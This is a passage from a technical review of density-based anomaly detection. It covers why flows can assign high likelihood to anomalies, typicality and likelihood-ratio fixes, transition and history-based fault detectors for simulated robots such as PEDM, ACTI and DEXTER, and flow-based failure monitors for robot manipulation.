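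A very small modeling error can be enough to give anomalies high likelihood. Suppose a model draws from a good CIFAR-10 model 99.9 percent of the time and from a good SVHN model otherwise. Including SVHN lowers the log-likelihood of each CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.0014 bits in total, which is too little to notice in training. SVHN images would lose at most 10 bits relative to the SVHN model, or 0.003 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues' SVHN flow averaged 2.06 bits per dimension on SVHN images, so the mixture would still give them a much higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images get.

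A poor choice of model can have the same effect without any neural network. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example of a fitted Gaussian that peaks at a point highly atypical of the data, like the single Gaussian that peaked at the pillar. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) defend the typical-set view. They use the success of their own test to argue that a failed likelihood test does not necessarily mean the model is badly calibrated.

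The formula above resolves much of this disagreement. If the distributions don't overlap and the model is perfect, KL(Q ‖ p_θ) is infinite and normal data always receive higher likelihood. A slight error in the model makes the KL term finite, and the difference in entropy can then decide the ranking. For such images, estimation error makes the paradox possible, and their simplicity determines which dataset receives higher likelihood. In the Gaussian example, the distributions overlap, so the paradox can occur even with a perfect model. Sensor readings are often more like that example, because a fault that damps a signal produces values that also occur in normal operation.

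### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect density estimate would not determine which inputs are anomalous. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out that an invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about an input but can change its density.

Let x be a vehicle's speed as a fraction of its top speed, with density p(x) = 2x on [0, 1]. Low speeds are rare, and a threshold of 0.2 flags speeds below 0.1, which make up 1 percent of the data. Another designer records kinetic energy, which is proportional to y = x². By the change-of-variables formula that flows also use, the density of y is

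p(x) / |dy/dx| = 2x / 2x = 1.

Suppose a vehicle's speed x has density 2x on [0, 1]. A detector that flags low-density speeds rates the slowest as the most unusual. The energy x² is uniform on [0, 1], so a detector that uses energy has nothing to flag. With y = x⁴, the density is 1/(2x²), so a third detector rates the slowest speeds as the most normal. All three detectors use the exact distribution of the same journeys, but they differ in which moments they rate as unusual.

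A nonlinear change of coordinates can change which points have the highest density. Linear changes, such as converting metres to feet or dividing each reading by its standard deviation, multiply every density by the same constant and so preserve the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, every continuous distribution has a change of coordinates that makes it uniform, and that other changes can produce any ranking. Typicality tests have the same weakness, because every point of a uniform distribution has the same log density and therefore passes.

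Density scoring is justified if anomalies are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. If q is the density of the anomalies, the best possible test flags inputs where p(x)/q(x) is small, which is the same as flagging small p(x) when q is constant. For example, a broken speed sensor might return uniformly random values between 0 and 1, so q(x) = 1 and the ratio is 2x. In terms of energy, y = x², q becomes 1/(2√y) and p becomes 1, so the ratio is 2√y = 2x. The ratio gives the same ranking in any coordinates, but the designer has to specify q. A flow score that leaves out the determinant, such as logpZO, also involves a choice of q, because it uses the density of the codes instead of the density of the original inputs.

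Anomaly detection requires some assumption about anomalies. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that for any test of single inputs, even one that uses the true density of normal data, there are anomalies it detects no better than chance. Suppose a faulty tilt sensor reports every leftward tilt as a rightward tilt of the same size. If normal tilts are distributed symmetrically around zero, each faulty reading has the same density as the correct one, so a detector that uses only the density of the tilt has an AUROC of 0.5.

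### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

A typicality test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick and colleagues use a version that averages the log likelihoods of a batch of inputs and flags the batch if the result is too far from the training average. They report that it detected the foreign data in several of the difficult image cases. In the 1,000-dimensional example, halving the spread moves the squared length 17 standard deviations below its mean, so even a single input would fail the test.

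The test needs larger batches to detect small differences, and Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that its performance falls noticeably as the batch shrinks to one input. The test also assumes that a batch is either entirely normal or entirely anomalous, which Kirichenko and colleagues consider unrealistic for most applications. This assumption is more reasonable for robots, whose faults often last many time steps, but consecutive states are so similar that 50 of them carry much less information than 50 independent images.

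A typicality test misses anomalies with ordinary likelihoods. In the Gaussian example, if the standard deviation of 500 numbers falls to 0.5 and that of the other 500 rises to 1.32, the squared length still averages about 1,000. Density scores and typicality test results therefore change little, even though the distribution of every number has changed.

Likelihood ratios compare the model with a second model that captures only general properties of the data. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that the statistics of the background, such as the plain areas of an image, dominate the likelihood. Its method trains the second model on altered inputs with strong regularization, so that this model learns little beyond the background. Subtracting the second model's log likelihood from the first model's removes most of the background's contribution. The method achieved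 the best results at the time on a dataset of bacterial DNA and improved detection on images.

Serrà and colleagues' complexity score is a likelihood ratio in which an ordinary image compressor replaces the second model. It subtracts the compressed size from the model's bits per dimension. If a PNG file needed 2.0 bits per dimension for a house number and 4.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, the model's 2.39 and 3.46 would become scores of 0.39 and −1.04, and the house number would correctly look more anomalous. Likelihood ratios don't depend on the coordinates, but they work only if the second model's distribution resembles that of the anomalies. Robot states also have no standard compressor like PNG that could serve as the second model.

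### Density of states estimation

Morningstar and colleagues' density of states estimation (DoSE) asks how common a likelihood is, instead of how high it is. It uses several statistics of each input, so an anomaly with an ordinary likelihood can still stand out in another way. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Train a density model on normal data.
2. Compute several statistics for each training input. For a flow, these can include the log likelihood and its two parts, the Gaussian term and the log determinant.
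3. Fit a one-dimensional kernel density estimate to each statistic.
4. Score a new input by the sum of the log densities of its statistics, and choose the threshold on held-out normal data.

House numbers had unusually high determinant terms under the CIFAR-10 flow, so a kernel density estimate of that term would give many of them a low density. Summing log densities assumes that the statistics are independent, but the parts of a likelihood rarely are. Morningstar and colleagues therefore also tried a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around all the statistics jointly. They report better results than other unsupervised methods on difficult image benchmarks. The designer still has to choose statistics that the anomalies will affect.

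Kim and Yoon compared several of these remedies using the same type of flow. The table shows the AUROC for four pairs of datasets, with the training data named first. The mixture in the fifth row works much like DoSE, and the last two rows show SPEM, a newer method.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
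| Complexity score | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.991 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.964 | 0.087 |
| Gaussian mixture over several statistics | 0.892 | 0.405 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Feature similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The complexity score, typicality test, likelihood ratio and mixture all did far better than plain likelihood on house numbers. But each did worse than plain likelihood on at least one other pair of datasets, and the likelihood ratio's performance fell from 0.979 to 0.087 when the flow was trained on digits and tested on clothing. A designer who doesn't know whether faults will be simpler or more complex than normal data can't tell which correction will help.

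### Newer remedies

Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM) adds noise to raise the entropy of inputs that differ from the training data. It first uses a pretrained image network to measure the similarity λ between an input's features and those of the nearest training image. It then adds noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ) and scores the noisy image by the flow's likelihood. The standard deviation is 0.02 for an image with a similarity of 0.95 and 0.16 for one with a similarity of 0.6.

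Most of the method's performance comes from the pretrained network. Similarity alone matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs, and Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM is better. SPEM worked about as well when they gave the flow only noise of the appropriate strength instead of the image. This is strong evidence that entropy drives a flow's likelihood, but it gives little reason to use the flow as a detector.

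With artificial similarity values that separated the datasets less well, SPEM reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.76 for similarity alone. However, this test used flows trained on house numbers, for which likelihood alone already achieves an AUROC above 0.99, so the added noise lowered performance.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied anomalies that affect only a small part of the input, using F5-TTS, a speech generator trained with flow matching, to find mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children. A recording contains so many numbers that one wrong sound barely changes its likelihood. Their method traces the full recording back to noise but counts only the divergence from the numbers that belong to the sound being checked. The rest of the recording still influences the path, so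 the speaker's voice and the background noise serve as context.

Even with this local focus, likelihood did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.641. Comparing it with the likelihood under a second condition raised the AUROC to 0.668. The straightness of the path to the noise reached 0.738 with the same kind of comparison, but only 0.516, close to chance, without it. Flow matching trains on straight lines, so familiar inputs should follow straighter paths. Measuring straightness also does not require the divergence, which is slow to compute.

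Cao and colleagues also tested a form of typicality, the distance of the noise vector from the shell where Gaussian samples should lie. It reached 0.578 by itself and 0.391 in the comparison, worse than chance. A speech-recognition method built for the task reached 0.915. Path straightness is a promising additional signal, but Cao and colleagues tested it on only one real task and say it needs to be confirmed in other applications.

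### From images to physical states

The paradox appears to be much rarer in tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on 47 datasets, most with fewer than 100 variables. Scoring by plain likelihood gave an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of 14 methods. It fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where 8 of the 13 other methods did too. Plain likelihood also beat the typicality test on average. A two-sided test uses some of its permitted false alarms to flag unusually high likelihoods, which helps little if few anomalies have them.

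Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to dimension and correlation. In one experiment, they reduced images to roughly independent components. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on SVHN house numbers rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. Using fewer components weakened the paradox, but the detector still performed below chance. Dimension can't be the only factor, because Kirichenko and colleagues raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 and SVHN from about 0.06 to 0.73 by fitting a flow to 1,792 features of a pretrained network, more than half the number of pixel values.

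To measure correlation, Kim and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the data fill. The estimate was at most 2 percent of the number of pixel values for four image collections, but 39 to 81 percent of the number of variables for four typical tables. It was below half the number of variables for 82 percent of the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank in the top two, but this share means little without the corresponding share for the other 19 tables.

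For a robot, the kind of fault probably matters more than the number of readings. Noise and sudden shifts usually push readings outwards and lower their density, but a frozen sensor or a stalled robot can produce simpler data than normal operation does. If eight independent Gaussian readings all lose half their spread, perhaps because a filter smooths them too strongly, the AUROC of the exact density is 0.03. With a single reading, it is still only 0.30. A Gaussian density also did worse than chance on CartPole, which has four state variables.

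A two-sided threshold catches some of these faults. With the eight damped readings and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per step, a one-sided test on the density detects almost none of the faulty steps, while a test that splits the false alarms equally between high and low densities detects about 63 percent. However, the two-sided test slightly raises the squared distance limit for detecting ordinary faults, from 15.5 to 17.5.

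The results on tabular data are therefore somewhat reassuring for densities over single physical states, but less so for densities over camera images or long windows of readings. In a window of lander states, each state is easy to predict from the one before it, much as a pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. A flow fitted to such windows can assign high density to smooth motion and even higher density to a craft that hardly moves.

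## Densities over transitions and short histories

A density over single states cannot detect a fault that changes how one state leads to the next but leaves each state ordinary. One remedy is to fit a density to transitions, so that the score depends on how likely the next state is given the current state and action. Another is to score a short history of readings, which can also expose patterns that develop over many steps.

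### Ordinary states in the wrong order

Suppose one burst of the lander's main engine raises its vertical velocity by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The engine then loses half its thrust, so a burst at a velocity of −0.30 brings the lander to −0.25 instead of −0.20. The observed change of 0.05 is five standard deviations below the prediction. The transition's negative log density is therefore (0.05 / 0.01)² / 2 = 12.5 nats higher than for a change of exactly 0.10, which means its density is about 270,000 times lower.

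A density over speeds alone would miss this fault. If vertical speeds in normal flight have a mean of −0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the scores for −0.20 and −0.25 differ by less than 0.1 nats, and the faulty speed, −0.25, is rated slightly more normal. The transition density detects the fault better because the change in speed is much more predictable than the speed itself. In gusty wind, where the change might have a standard deviation of 0.05, the same fault would add only 0.5 nats to the anomaly score.

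A neural network can learn such a density by predicting a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each reading of the next state. With a Gaussian for each reading, the score is

−log p(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ [(s′ᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² + log σᵢ] + constant,

where μᵢ and σᵢ depend on the state s and action a. Training minimizes the average of this score over normal transitions. The log σᵢ term stops the network from excusing every error by predicting a huge standard deviation. Many models predict the change s′ − s instead of s′. This does not affect the density, because subtracting a known state only shifts it.

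The density of a whole transition has two factors:

p(s, a, s′) = p(s, a) · p(s′ | s, a).

The first factor describes how familiar the state and action are, and the second how plausible the outcome is. A detector that uses only the second can miss a craft that has entered unfamiliar states but still moves predictably. A detector that uses the product covers both cases, but a rare state can raise its score more than a small fault.

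Including the action helps detect a delayed sensor. In one LunarLander test, Mittag and colleagues replaced the readings in recorded flights with readings from up to ten steps earlier and left the recorded actions unchanged. Detectors that scored single states were at chance, with AUROCs of 0.504 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.509 for a kernel density estimate. A model of how one state follows another, without the action, reached only 0.517. Apart from one jump when the delay begins, the delayed readings are those of a normal flight, so every step in them is plausible, but the actions no longer match the motion. Two detectors that used the action, ACTI and PEDM, reached about 0.68 and 0.733. They probably missed the stretches in which the policy repeated the same action, because a delay makes little difference there.

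The delay in this test existed only in the recording, so it didn't affect the policy's actions. If the delay occurred in a real flight, the policy would act on old readings, and the craft might soon swing into unusual states that a density over single states could detect.

### PEDM: the nearest of many predictions

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues learns a transition density but does not use it directly as the score. It works as follows:

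1. Record 50 episodes of the trained policy and keep 90 percent of the data for training.
2. Train five networks, each on its own random resample of the transitions. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for every reading of the next state.
3. In operation, draw 200 possible next states from each network's Gaussian at every step, 1,000 in total.
4. Compute the mean squared difference between each of these samples and the observed next state. The smallest difference is the anomaly score.

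Taking the minimum error means that a single good prediction is enough for a transition to count as normal. This is useful when several outcomes are normal. For example, a leg just above the ground may or may not touch down in the next step. If the networks' predictions include both outcomes, some samples will be close to whichever happens, while the average error would be large in either case. Haider and colleagues found that the minimum worked better than the mean, median or maximum.

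The score is the distance to the nearest of 1,000 samples, which is a nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1, so it roughly estimates the predicted density at the observed state. The score and the exact density differ most when a network predicts a reading with great confidence. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.001, an error of 0.01 adds 50 nats to the exact negative log-density but only 0.0001 to the squared error. If a network is slightly overconfident, the exact density can therefore cause false alarms that the sampled score avoids.

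In a comparison under severe disturbances, the sampled score did better than the exact density in all four tasks. The gap grew with the number of state variables, from 0.96 against 0.95 in CartPole to 0.93 against 0.84 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 23 variables. Haider and colleagues explain this by the typical set, and describe sampling as a way to measure the distance to it, but overconfident variances seem at least as likely an explanation. Even with sampling, an observation at the predicted mean gets a lower anomaly score than a typical one. If an observation has 17 readings, each with a standard deviation of 1, its squared distance to a random sample averages 17 when it is at the mean and 34 when it is typical.

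Severe disturbances included heavier body parts, altered actions and outside forces. PEDM's average AUROC in each of the four tasks was between 0.85 and 0.96, compared with 0.39 to 0.69 for a Gaussian over single states. The difference was largest in CartPole, where the policy corrected the disturbances so well that its reward fell by only 2 percent. The pole stayed in familiar positions, but each action had an unusual effect. The AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance in CartPole improved from 0.49 to 0.65 when it used the action and next state as well as the current state. This is still far below PEDM's 0.96, probably because the distance also depends on how rare the current state is.

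PEDM is weaker when a fault barely changes any single step. Its AUROC for slowly drifting sensor readings was 0.57 in CartPole and 0.63 for a simulated walking robot, but at least 0.99 in both for strong random noise.

### A transition detector with a guarantee

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, want a detector to find both environments that behave differently than in training and states that the policy seldom visited in training. They argue that transition models like PEDM miss these rarely visited states. PEDM's use of the minimum may contribute to this, because if the five networks disagree in an unfamiliar state, their widely scattered predictions make it more likely that one of them is close to the observed state.

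Their detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders, whose encoders and decoders also receive the previous state. The score is the reconstruction error of the new state, so the detector does not compute a density. The action is not an input, because a fixed policy chooses it from the previous state. Such a detector would therefore have the same difficulty as the state-only transition model in the test with delayed recordings.

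To set the threshold, the detector collects the errors of all five networks during normal operation, sorts them, and takes the error at position δ in the ranking, where δ is a fraction the designer chooses. It raises an alarm only if all five errors for a new transition reach the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ if the calibration set is large and representative of the training environment.

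That condition isn't enough, because normal data contain no information about the errors that anomalies produce. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of normal errors, so 95 percent of normal errors exceed it. At least 95 percent of anomalous errors will exceed it too if anomalies tend to produce errors at least as large as those of normal transitions. That assumption is plausible for many faults, but the transitions of a stalled craft that hardly moves may be easier to reconstruct than those of normal flight.

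Requiring all five networks to agree weakens the guarantee further. If the networks' errors on anomalous transitions were independent and no larger than on normal ones, all five would exceed the threshold for 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, of anomalous transitions. The same share of normal transitions would raise a false alarm. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate leads to many false alarms, and they use several networks to reduce them. Conformal methods normally limit false alarms instead. A threshold near the 95th percentile of normal errors keeps false alarms to about 5 percent but does not guarantee any detection rate.

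The experiments measured AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold and so cannot test the guarantee. With altered physics or randomly disturbed actions, the detector reached 0.762 in LunarLander, compared with 0.648 for PEDM. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the detector reached 0.814 and PEDM reached 0.799. Some of the altered environments were probably almost normal. For example, the lander's wind setting was 0.3 in training and varied from 0 to 40 in the tests, and no detector could reliably separate the mildest of these cases from normal flight.

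### ACTI: forward and reverse models

Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), by Mittag and colleagues, began with the idea that a large prediction error can mean either that the transition is anomalous or only that it is hard to predict. If a second model that predicts backwards in time has the same difficulty, comparing the two models' errors might cancel it out.

ACTI trains two small networks on normal transitions. The forward network predicts the change from s to s′, given s and a. The reverse network predicts the step back from s′ to s, given s′ and the same action. ACTI treats the errors of each network as Gaussian, with a covariance matrix estimated from normal data, which gives two densities, q_f and q_r. The raw score is the difference between their logarithms:

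i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a).

Normal values of i change during an episode, because a descent through open air is easier to predict than a landing. ACTI therefore records normal flights and computes the mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of i at each time step t. The corrected score is |i − μ(t)| / σ(t), and ACTI averages it over the last 20 steps. For example, if i averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 at step 50 of normal flights, and 1 with a standard deviation of 2 at step 300, then an i of 3 has a corrected score of 6 at step 50 but only 1 at step 300.

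Correcting each time step separately, instead of using one mean and standard deviation for the whole episode, raised the AUROC by 0.009 and triggered the first alarm about 16 steps earlier. However, this method assumes that episodes follow a similar schedule. A car that waits at a red light for a minute would reach every later part of its route at an unusual time step.

#### Does the action help?

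Mittag and colleagues tested whether including the action helps by comparing ACTI with a version that left the action out of both networks. They used six simulated tasks, ten policies per task and four types of fault: noisy readings, readings set to zero, a sudden shift of all readings and a stuck actuator. Including the action raised the average AUROC by 0.010 and cut the detection delay by about 6 steps.

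The gain in AUROC is small partly because the policies were almost deterministic. If a policy nearly always fires the left engine when the craft tilts right, the state already reveals the action. Mittag and colleagues expect a larger benefit for policies that vary their actions more. The gain is also limited because three of the four faults disturb the readings directly and are visible without the action. For delayed readings in LunarLander, which were not part of this average, including the action raised the AUROC from 0.517 to about 0.68.

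Detecting a fault that depends on the action does not always require a model that includes the action. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, one fault reduced movement only after a particular type of action. The state-only version and ACTI detected it about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.897 and 0.894, probably because the reduced movement was unusual whatever the action had been.

#### Does the reverse model help?

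ACTI-Forward uses only −log q_f, with the same correction and smoothing as ACTI. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, which was not statistically significant, but it raised alarms about 2 steps sooner, a significant difference. The reverse model therefore brought no measurable benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend ACTI-Forward.

They suggest two reasons. The correction by time step may already remove most of the difficulty that the reverse model was supposed to cancel. The two networks also learn from the same transitions and actions, so their errors may be too similar for the second to add much.

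Bayes' rule points to a more basic problem. If both densities were exact, their difference would be

log p(s′ | s, a) − log p(s | s′, a) = log p(s′ | a) − log p(s | a).

The right side compares how common s′ is after action a with how common s is before it, so it does not depend on whether s can lead to s′. For example, a reading might change slowly, with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 between consecutive steps. A sudden jump from 1 to −1 is almost impossible, and it adds the same amount, nearly 100 nats, to the forward and reverse models' scores. The difference between the scores is therefore 0, which is also the average for normal transitions.

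ACTI still detected most faults, presumably because its two networks' errors on unfamiliar transitions do not cancel exactly. Better models could therefore make this kind of comparison less useful. In the Breakout task, the sign of the difference carried almost no information. The AUROC was 0.922 when ACTI measured deviations from normal in both directions, but 0.491 when it used the signed difference.

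ACTI-Forward also measures deviations in both directions, which makes it a typicality test at each time step. It can therefore flag transitions that are unusually easy to predict, such as those of a stalled robot. Mittag and colleagues tried adding a score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action to ACTI, but this did not improve the AUROC and delayed alarms by almost 5 steps. A fault that moves a robot into unfamiliar states without disturbing its motion would be a better test of that addition.

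### Networks with memory

If the state contains everything that determines what happens next, a transition density is enough to describe a longer sequence. Given the actions, the log density of a window is the log density of its first state plus those of its transitions. For a window of twenty lander states, the model then has to cover eight numbers at a time instead of 160. If something outside the state has lasting effects, such as hidden wind or a sensor error that persists from one reading to the next, a transition density is no longer enough and the detector needs a longer history.

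Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step. A separate network predicts each reading from all earlier readings in the episode, but not from the actions. Given a number between 0 and 1, it returns the corresponding quantile of the predicted distribution, so an input of 0.5 gives the median. Random inputs therefore produce samples of the next reading, but the network provides no formula for their density. Each model in an ensemble of five draws eight samples, and the anomaly score is the average absolute difference between the 40 samples and the actual readings.

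Memory improved detection. When Danesh and Fern replaced it with a fixed window of past readings, the average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 for Acrobot, a two-part pendulum, and from 0.87 to 0.80 for Ant. In LunarLander, the full method had an AUROC of 1.00 for sensor faults but 0.82 for changes in the dynamics, such as wind or weaker engines. It also raised false alarms in 7 to 8 percent of normal time steps, or about 35 to 40 in a 500-step flight.

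The networks can also predict 10 or 20 steps ahead by feeding their predictions back in as inputs. This improved detection of slow sensor drift, because small changes had time to add up, but made detection worse when a sensor suddenly dropped to zero.

These results may depend on having a lot of data. Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 normal episodes for each task. When Haider and colleagues tested the method on their own severe disturbances with 50 episodes, its AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.67. They also could not reproduce the original results.

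### DEXTER and isolation forests

DEXTER, by Nasvytis and colleagues, summarizes the last ten steps instead of predicting the next one. For each reading, it computes 794 features of the ten values, including their median, number of peaks, autocorrelation and frequency content. A separate isolation forest for each reading scores these features, and DEXTER averages the scores to get the anomaly score.

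An isolation forest is a collection of random trees. The algorithm builds each tree from a sample of the normal data. It picks a random feature, splits the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and repeats this on each resulting group until the points are separated. Points in sparse regions need fewer splits, so a short average path through the trees means a high anomaly score. For 256 evenly spaced values of a single feature, separating the highest takes about 6 splits on average, while separating a randomly chosen one takes about 10.

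The path length is related to density but doesn't estimate it. A new value above the highest training value ends up in the same group as that value, however far away it is, so the forest cannot rank extreme faults by severity.

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER to detect errors that persist over time. In their tests, normal data contained noise that was independent from step to step, and the anomaly made each noise value depend on earlier ones without making the noise stronger. In the simplest test, where the only reading was the noise itself, DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.89 when each value depended on the one before, while PEDM reached 0.51. A one-step model like PEDM, when trained on independent noise, learns to predict the average whatever the previous value was, so correlated noise of the same strength produces the same errors on average.

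Even an exact density over the ten-step window would fail here. For independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the negative log density depends only on the sum of the ten squared values, which averages 10 for both normal and faulty noise. But if the correlation between consecutive faulty values is 0.95, most faulty windows have a smaller sum than most normal ones, and a few have much larger sums that raise the average to 10. The AUROC is about 0.35, worse than chance. This is an example of the likelihood paradox, which occurs here because correlated noise has lower entropy than independent noise. An autocorrelation feature avoids the problem because it measures the correlation directly.

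DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with noisy readings and in 11 of 12 tests in which the noise altered the state itself. PEDM did much better than DEXTER on severe one-step disturbances. In CartPole, its AUROCs for these were 0.90 to 1.00, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER. DEXTER scored higher on minor disturbances in the same task, at 0.72 to 0.76. A stronger fault should be easier to detect, so DEXTER's score may have depended partly on something else, such as the time within the episode.

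### DEEDEE: two features

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 features with two and kept the isolation forests. The first feature is the mean of the window. The second is the similarity between the latest value and the nine before it, s · exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of the nine squared differences and s and σ are constants. The mean responds to lasting shifts, and the similarity to changes in how the reading varies within the window.

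In 12 tests with noisy readings, DEEDEE's average AUROC was 0.86 and DEXTER's was 0.81. In another 12 tests, where the noise altered the state, the averages were 0.79 and 0.70. Neither of DEEDEE's two features measures autocorrelation, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why the method detects correlated noise.

Both features respond strongly to correlation. The mean of ten independent values with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.32, because positive and negative values largely cancel. If consecutive values have a correlation of 0.95, they tend to have the same sign, and the standard deviation of the mean rises to 0.92. A detector that used only the size of this mean would have an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 that a version of DEEDEE with only the mean reached in five of six CartPole tests with noisy readings. The second feature also changes, because the average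 d falls from 18 to about 4.

DEEDEE's constant σ is a practical drawback because choosing the value that detects faults best requires examples of faults. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned it on 100 validation episodes. DEEDEE's results on severe disturbances depended on the task. In Reacher, a task with a simulated robot arm, its AUROCs were 0.65 to 0.72, while PEDM's were at least 0.95 on four of the five disturbance types. In Pusher, another simulated arm task, DEEDEE did better than PEDM on four of the five types.

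DEXTER and DEEDEE both score each reading separately and do not use actions. Two speed sensors that contradict each other may each look normal over ten steps, and averaging over many readings can hide a fault in one. Delayed readings are also hard to detect, since a window of them looks like a window from a normal flight. DEXTER's AUROC for delayed readings in LunarLander was 0.508.

### Which scores are densities

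Only ACTI and ACTI-Forward compute scores from an explicit log density, and they raise alarms based on how far that log density deviates from its normal value. The other methods predict samples, measure reconstruction error or isolate unusual features.

| Detector | Input besides the newest state | Basis of the score | Explicit density? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI-Forward | Previous state and action | Gaussian log density of the change | Yes |
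| ACTI | Previous state and action | Difference between two log densities | Yes, two |
| PEDM | Previous state and action | Distance to the nearest sampled prediction | Learned, but not used as the score |
| Prashant and colleagues | Previous state | Reconstruction error | No |
| Danesh and Fern | All earlier readings | Average distance to sampled predictions | No |
| DEXTER | Previous nine steps | Isolation of 794 features per reading | No |
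| DEEDEE | Previous nine steps | Isolation of two features per reading | No |

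## Flow-based monitors for robot manipulation

A robot arm that folds towels or picks up needles receives camera images as well as joint readings, and its movements can vary greatly between successful runs. Since 2025, several research groups have built monitors for such robots using normalizing flows and flow matching. Their results suggest that the input to the density model matters more than the type of model.

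The robots learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task dozens or hundreds of times, and a network, called the policy, learns to produce similar actions from similar observations. Many recent policies use diffusion or flow matching to turn random noise into a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk and then generates a new one. Because the noise is random, the same observation can lead to different actions, such as grasping a cup from the left or from the right.

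The monitor also learns only from successful runs, because failures are too varied to collect in advance. For example, one policy for putting a square nut on a peg sometimes dropped the nut too early or too late, sometimes left it tilted, and sometimes never picked it up.

### FAIL-Detect: the length of the noise vector

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) introduced a monitoring framework, FAIL-Detect, and a new anomaly score for it, logpZO. Each observation O combines image features and robot readings from the last two time steps, for a total of 274 numbers in the square-nut task and 4,176 in a task with a real towel. A flow-matching network learns to map observations from successful demonstrations to Gaussian noise. The monitor uses this network to map a new observation to a noise vector Z, and the anomaly score is the squared length ‖Z‖². A longer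 Z has a lower density under the Gaussian. If the observations were themselves Gaussian and the flow were exact, this score would equal the squared Mahalanobis distance.

The score leaves out the divergence integral, which is slow to compute exactly and noisy to estimate. This makes the score fast to compute, but it is no longer a density of the observation. As a result, a point between two clusters, like the pillar in the robot's path, can score as normal.

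Dropping the divergence can also help, because the determinant, its counterpart in Glow, raised the likelihood of house-number images. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) later compared logpZO, which omits the divergence, with the log density that includes it on two sets of real-robot tasks. logpZO had average AUROCs of 0.669 and 0.671, while the log density had 0.530 and 0.467, about the same as guessing.

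A one-sided threshold on ‖Z‖² accepts any observation that maps too close to the origin. In the towel task, Gaussian noise vectors score about 4,176, so an observation scoring 1,000 would lie far outside the typical set, but the monitor would rate it as extremely normal.

This problem applies to monitors that follow the full path to the noise. Xu and colleagues' step-by-step description uses a single step instead:

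Z = O + f(O, 0),

where f(O, 0) is the network's predicted direction from the observation to the noise. At the start of the path, the input contains no noise yet, so the network cannot know which noise vector it will be paired with. Its best prediction is the average direction, which is −O because the noise averages zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore give Z = 0 for every familiar observation, not a Gaussian sample as Xu and colleagues state. The one-step score measures how badly the network reproduces −O, which makes it closer to an autoencoder's reconstruction error than to a density. It can still detect unfamiliar observations, but only if the network reproduces them poorly.

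Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks: placing a nut, moving a can, assembling a frame with a hanging tool, and passing a hammer between two arms. For policies based on flow matching, they recorded 1,000 normal runs per task and 2,000 in which the camera moved up 10 centimetres partway through. They also had a pair of real arms fold a towel and clean up a spill, with up to 50 test runs per setting. Changes to the real tasks included a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and a green towel instead of a white or grey one.

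The other scores included three that later papers also use:

- STAC samples 256 action chunks at every step and measures how much they disagree with the previous step's chunks about the same future moments.
- PCA-kmeans measures the distance from an observation's compressed features to the nearest of 64 cluster centres.
- Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to imitate another whose random weights never change. The imitation is good on familiar inputs and tends to be poor on others.

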